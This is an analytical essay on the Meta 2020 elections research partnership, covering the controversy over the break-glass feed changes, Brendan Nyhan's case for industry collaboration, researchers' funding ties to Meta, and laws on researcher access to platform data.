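Bak-Coleman and colleagues are harsher, calling the measures "secret" and comparing them to fitting factories with air filters only while someone is measuring the pollution. The analogy implies that Meta cleaned up its feed because academics were watching, which the evidence doesn't support. Meta made the changes to limit the spread of false claims about the election, and kept them in force for more than two months after the experiment ended. The measures were not entirely secret either, though the public still doesn't know exactly when most of them began or what each one did.

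The critics argue more convincingly that pre-registration could not have prevented the problem. It committed the academics to their plans, but Meta had made no such commitment about its algorithm, and the academics' control rights did not let them stop the company from changing the product during the experiment. This supports Wagner's case against using the project as a model. "Transparent" is also a generous description of a paper that did not mention the changes.

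### The argument over who coded the variables

The break-glass measures came up again in a 2025 dispute in the journal PNAS. That June, Krause, Freiling and Scheufele published an article there about the changing information environment for science. Freiling said in a University of Utah statement that scientists had to ask whether they were finding true results or the results platforms wanted them to find.

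González-Bailón and Lazer, who led the partnership's paper on ideological segregation, objected that November in a letter, *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025). They agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. But they rejected the claim that recent studies had given industry partners "control over the coding of variables", meaning decisions about how to turn raw records into categories such as "conservative" or "untrustworthy". They also denied that the research was part of an effort by platforms to absolve themselves of responsibility.

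In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, Krause and colleagues argued that when academics depend on a platform's own classifiers and definitions, other scientists cannot properly replicate the findings, and peer reviewers cannot assess the work if the academics don't disclose this dependence. They added that none of the original papers had explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures.

González-Bailón and Lazer were right to object to the word "control", at least for Nyhan's experiment. The research team itself classified pages and groups, using scores from Facebook's classifier. The complaint about disclosure doesn't fit the paper on that experiment either, because the paper describes the classifier.

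But the academics could not rebuild the classifier or replace it with their own. They also depended on Meta for the experiment on untrustworthy sources, in which Meta's fact-checking program determined which sources counted as untrustworthy. UTS notes that every measurement tool in that study was part of Meta's systems.

Freiling returned to the subject in 2026 with Raffael Heiss, in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*. They worried that a platform can define a concept as it likes and then share only the data that match its definition. They wrote that they did not mean to criticize the partnership's academics, who had taken precautions against Meta's influence.

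## How does Brendan Nyhan defend the partnership, and what does he concede?

Nyhan argues that social scientists need data that only companies hold, and that for now they have to negotiate with the companies for it. He concedes that this leaves researchers dependent on a company's good faith, and that there is reason to worry about its motives. He also wants governments to require companies to provide access, so that researchers would no longer need to ask for it.

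Nyhan has said much less about whether the academics' deal with Meta was good. His most direct comments are one quoted sentence and a paraphrase in a July 2023 news story in Science. In a long podcast interview that autumn, he talked about the study and about data access in general, but not about Wagner's criticism of Meta's control.

### What Nyhan has said

In April 2022, before the partnership had published anything, Nyhan and his co-authors argued in Scientific American's *It’s Time to Open the Black Box of Social Media* that lawmakers should make social media companies share data with independent researchers. They called the companies "stingy about releasing data", especially when the findings might be unwelcome. They listed questions the data could answer, such as whether warning labels reduce the spread of false posts and whether ad systems show some groups more scams and fewer job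 openings. Without this knowledge, they warned, new laws could miss the real harms or make them worse.

The op-ed praised Twitter and Reddit as helpful, but added that "we can't depend on the goodwill of a few businesses" whose policies might change under a new owner. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October. By the following summer, both companies had restricted the interfaces that researchers used to collect data.

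Deen Freelon, another of the partnership's academics, mentioned these restrictions to Kai Kupferschmidt, who wrote the *Science* story. Freelon thought scientists might now have to rely more on collaborations with companies like Meta. Nyhan told Kupferschmidt that access to proprietary data was one of the most important frontiers of social science, and that it "requires negotiating these one-off collaboration agreements", according to ArnoldIT's *Recent Facebook Experiments Rely on Proprietary Meta Data* (2023). In the same story, Kupferschmidt paraphrased Nyhan's concessions about good faith and motives, so it is hard to tell how strongly Nyhan put them.

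Ethan Zuckerman's interview with Nyhan on the podcast Reimagining the Internet came out in two parts, in September and October 2023. In the first, *Facebook scores your politics with a number*, Nyhan said the team had had an "unprecedented opportunity" to measure what the whole adult US population saw on Facebook. In the second, Zuckerman asked how he would fix social media. Nyhan said he wasn't ready to recommend solutions because "I don't think we know what the problems are", which he blamed on the companies' secrecy and researchers' lack of access to data. He said he would start with transparency laws, such as a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Rob Portman and similar efforts in Europe.

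He then recommended a post in which Drew Dimmery, a co-author who used to work at Meta, treats the partnership's experiments as a template for regulation. Nyhan said that if companies ran such experiments with independent academics, regulators could learn whether a rule, such as one requiring chronological feeds, would improve anything they cared about.

In discussing the findings, Nyhan also made a stronger claim than the partnership's papers had. "We're not polarized because of social media," he said. His reasons were mainly historical. American politics was already bitterly partisan in the late 19th century, and the calmer decades after the Second World War depended on both parties keeping race off the national agenda. His conclusion may well be right, but three-month experiments could not have established it. He did think misinformation had contributed to the attempt to overturn the 2020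 election and to vaccine hesitancy, and wanted researchers to concentrate on such harms.

In 2024, Nyhan wrote about data access again in the Nature article *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, with Ceren Budak, David Rothschild, Emily Thorson and Duncan Watts. They called for more transparency from platforms, including collaborations with outside researchers.

### The argument put together

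Nyhan has never set out a full defense of the partnership in one place. His statements and those of his colleagues suggest an argument with four steps:

- Some important questions about social media require proprietary data. Nyhan has said this himself.
- Researchers currently have to get such data through one-off agreements with companies. This is also in his own words.
- Safeguards can make the resulting work credible. This comes mostly from the jointly written papers and from Tucker, who called the refusal of Meta's money crucial to the academics' independence.
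- Such studies are therefore worth doing now, while governments work on broader access. Nyhan has clearly endorsed broader access. That he thinks the studies worthwhile in the meantime is an inference, though a safe one, since he spent years on them and recommended Dimmery's template.

### What researchers can do without a company's permission

Researchers do have other ways to run experiments. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) describe several, including mock feeds in a laboratory, computer simulations, automated accounts and browser extensions that change what a volunteer sees. They consider each a compromise because laboratory studies are precise but unrealistic, simulations rest on often untestable assumptions, and interventions on live platforms can raise legal and ethical problems.

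Nyhan has done research of this kind himself. For a 2023 study of YouTube, he and four co-authors tracked the browsing of consenting volunteers. They found that a small number of people did most of the viewing of extremist videos.

Two recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, show that outsiders can also test the effects of a feed. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, writing in Science in 2025, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moved them up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more of them felt colder.

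In the other experiment, which appeared in Nature in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues paid almost 5,000 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved to the right on several issues. Switching away from it had no comparable effect, and neither switch measurably changed affective polarization. The partnership's experiment by Guess and colleagues only took Facebook's algorithm away, so its null result does not rule out that the algorithm had changed people's views when they first encountered it.

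But neither experiment could have replaced the partnership. A desktop browser extension misses what people see in a phone app. Gauthier's team could only compare the two feeds that X offered. No outsider could have measured the feeds of all adult US users or changed Facebook's own ranking, as Nyhan's team did.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues favor experiments on open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and test their own ranking systems. This would give researchers much more freedom, but Bluesky's users may not respond to changes the way Facebook's do.

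Nyhan is therefore right that some questions require a company's cooperation, especially those about how a particular platform's systems work and what all its users see. But researchers don't need that cooperation to test whether a feed can change political attitudes.

### What "no money from Meta" leaves out

The academics took no pay from Meta for the election study, but many of them had other ties to the company. The fullest list of these ties accompanies a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on political advertising by Allcott and colleagues. Nyhan disclosed that he had led or co-led a research grant funded directly by Meta. Meta had also paid for his food, travel or lodging at one event, and a related company had done so at another. The Guggenheim Foundation provided his additional support for the paper.

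His ties to Meta were not unusual among the paper's academics. Six of them reported direct research funding from the company, including Stroud and Tucker, who led the academic team. Stroud had also done paid consulting for Meta, and Tucker had accepted a fee for an event or for advice. Allcott had consulted on a matter related to Meta, and Gentzkow had worked for consulting firms whose clients included it.

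Nyhan's disclosure does not give the size of his grant or show whether it came before, during or after the election study. A small grant years earlier would matter less than a large one during the project. Either way, the claim that "the academics took no money from Meta" is true only of their work on this study, and without that qualification it could easily mislead readers.

Grants like these can affect what science as a whole concludes without making anyone dishonest. In their 2025 essay, Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company supports researchers whose methods or interests already suit it and then leaves them alone. Drug companies, for instance, funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and many of these scientists became prominent in their field. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call arrangements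 like the election study "performative collaboration", which a company enters mainly for its own practical purposes, such as good publicity.

Nyhan fits this pattern in one respect. He argued in a 2018 New York Times article that the political power of fake news and bots was "overblown", so Meta had little reason to object to him. But Stroud and Tucker, not Meta, chose him, and they also chose longtime critics of Facebook. Letting them choose was an unreliable way for Meta to get a lenient team, if it wanted one.

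The academics also had to trust Meta's data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that scholars had produced several papers from the Social Science One dataset before anyone discovered that it left out a large share of the users it was supposed to cover, though they found no sign that Facebook had done this on purpose. The election study's academics could review the code that prepared their data, which is an improvement, but outsiders still can't compare the results with an independent record of what happened on Facebook.

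Nyhan seems to judge research more by the researchers than by their employer. On the podcast, he described earlier work by Facebook employees as coming from "very credible social scientists". He probably meant a 2015 paper by Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, which separated the effects of users' choices from those of the algorithm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite that paper as an example of a company shifting blame to its users. The two views are closer than they sound, because a careful paper can still serve its sponsor's interests.

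### How common industry ties are

The best evidence on how common such ties are comes from Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They collected 295 articles about social media, by 1,210 authors, from Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them or collaborated with their employees in the three to five years before publication, depending on the journal's disclosure rules.

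About half of the articles (49%) had at least one such author, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20% of the articles. Most authors had no ties. The ties were concentrated among a small group who published often, and authors with six or more of these articles almost always had one. Academic editors with ties handled about a third of the articles whose editor the team could identify.

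These figures could be too low, because public records miss a lot. The team checked editors' CVs and found that public data included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them.

But the definition of a tie is also broad. One author out of 30 is enough to put an article in the tied group, and co-writing a paper with a company's employee counts the same as taking the company's money. The partnership's academics would therefore all count as tied to Meta for years after their first joint paper, even if they had never accepted anything from the company. The team also chose not to release its data because it could not hide the identities of the researchers it studied. That is reasonable, but it means others cannot easily check how the team classified particular people. Critics of the partnership make much the same complaint about Meta's data.

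The team also found that articles with industry ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, less common in research on the dynamics of platforms, and about as common in research on political behavior as in the whole sample. This fits the suspicion that companies steer attention toward users and away from products, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show this. Companies may change what researchers study, or they may fund people who were already interested in topics the companies like. The team also did not test whether articles with industry ties reach more favorable conclusions than independent ones on the same question.

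The election study tested Facebook's ranking, its reshare button and its political ads, which are all product features, so it is not a good example of the shift in topics. The more relevant worry is which features Meta would let the academics change, and a count of articles by topic cannot settle that.

### Kevin Munger's case for compulsion

Kevin Munger, a political scientist, accepts that the partnership produced unusually rigorous work but doubts how much anyone can learn from it. He argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that scientists normally find out whether a result applies elsewhere by repeating the study, which will not happen here. Meta's circumstances have changed since 2020, and the company has less reason to agree to another such project.

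This is a serious problem for treating the partnership as a first piece of evidence, because a first piece is most useful when a second will follow. Facebook's feed has also changed since 2020. Nyhan himself noted on the podcast that platforms were showing people more recommended posts from accounts they didn't follow, and that TikTok relied on such recommendations almost entirely.

Munger also thinks the partnership's statistical safeguards worked in Meta's favor. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger argues that pre-registration and corrections for multiple comparisons are a poor fit for expensive experiments that nobody can repeat, and that they bias findings toward null results. Such corrections make it easier to miss a real effect, which other teams could find if they were able to run the experiment again. Without the corrections,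 though, the academics would have reported more flukes.

He argues that governments should consider making such experiments compulsory, rather than asking whether it is ethical to allow them, and should require platforms to disclose their own effects. Nyhan comes fairly close to this when he endorses experiments as a template for regulation. However, he did not say on the podcast that companies should have to take part, and the requirements he has supported concern transparency and data.

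### What the law offers researchers

While the partnership was still under way, several people involved in it wanted the law to require access to platform data. In 2021, after Frances Haugen's leaks, the heads of CSMaP, the NYU center that Tucker co-directs, wrote in *Facebook, Open Your Data Trove* that it was critical for government to require platforms to open up more data. The bill Nyhan mentioned, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would let vetted researchers study the platforms. Edelson, in *After the Meta 2020 US Elections Research Partnership*, presented it as the way to build on the first four papers. But Baker writes in *Policy Is Urgently Necessary to Enable Social Media Research* that the bill "continues to languish in the Senate".

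*Imperfect Legislative Solutions for Researcher Access to Social Media Data*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that platforms should be free to refuse to share data, and that forcing them could violate the First Amendment, users' privacy and trade secrets. Privacy is the easiest of these objections to meet. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest secure rooms like those that hold US census data, with independent boards deciding who may enter. These measures would not resolve the First Amendment question.

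Europe has gone further with the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers request data that are not public, including some internal documents, according to NetLab UFRJ's *Regulating Data Transparency in Social Media*. The research has to concern systemic risks, such as illegal content or harm to public debate. Companies must also make it easier for researchers to get public data. In October 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had failed to do this, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Supporting Social Media Data Access*.

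Access is still hard to get in practice. Applicants to the Meta Content Library, the company's current tool for researchers, must submit a proposal with a fixed research question and get approval from an ethics board. Tech Policy Press' *The World's Growing Information Black Box* notes that universities have such boards, but most civil society groups don't.

Broad access to data would suit the research Nyhan most wants to see. He told Zuckerman that platforms should worry less about the typical user, who sees hardly any harmful content, and more about the small minority who see a great deal and may act on it. Such people are probably hard to recruit for an experiment, but they would appear in a platform's records. The Digital Services Act would not have been enough for his own experiment, though, because it gives researchers a right to data but doesn't require a company to change anyone's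 feed for them. A team repeating his study on Facebook would still need Meta to agree.
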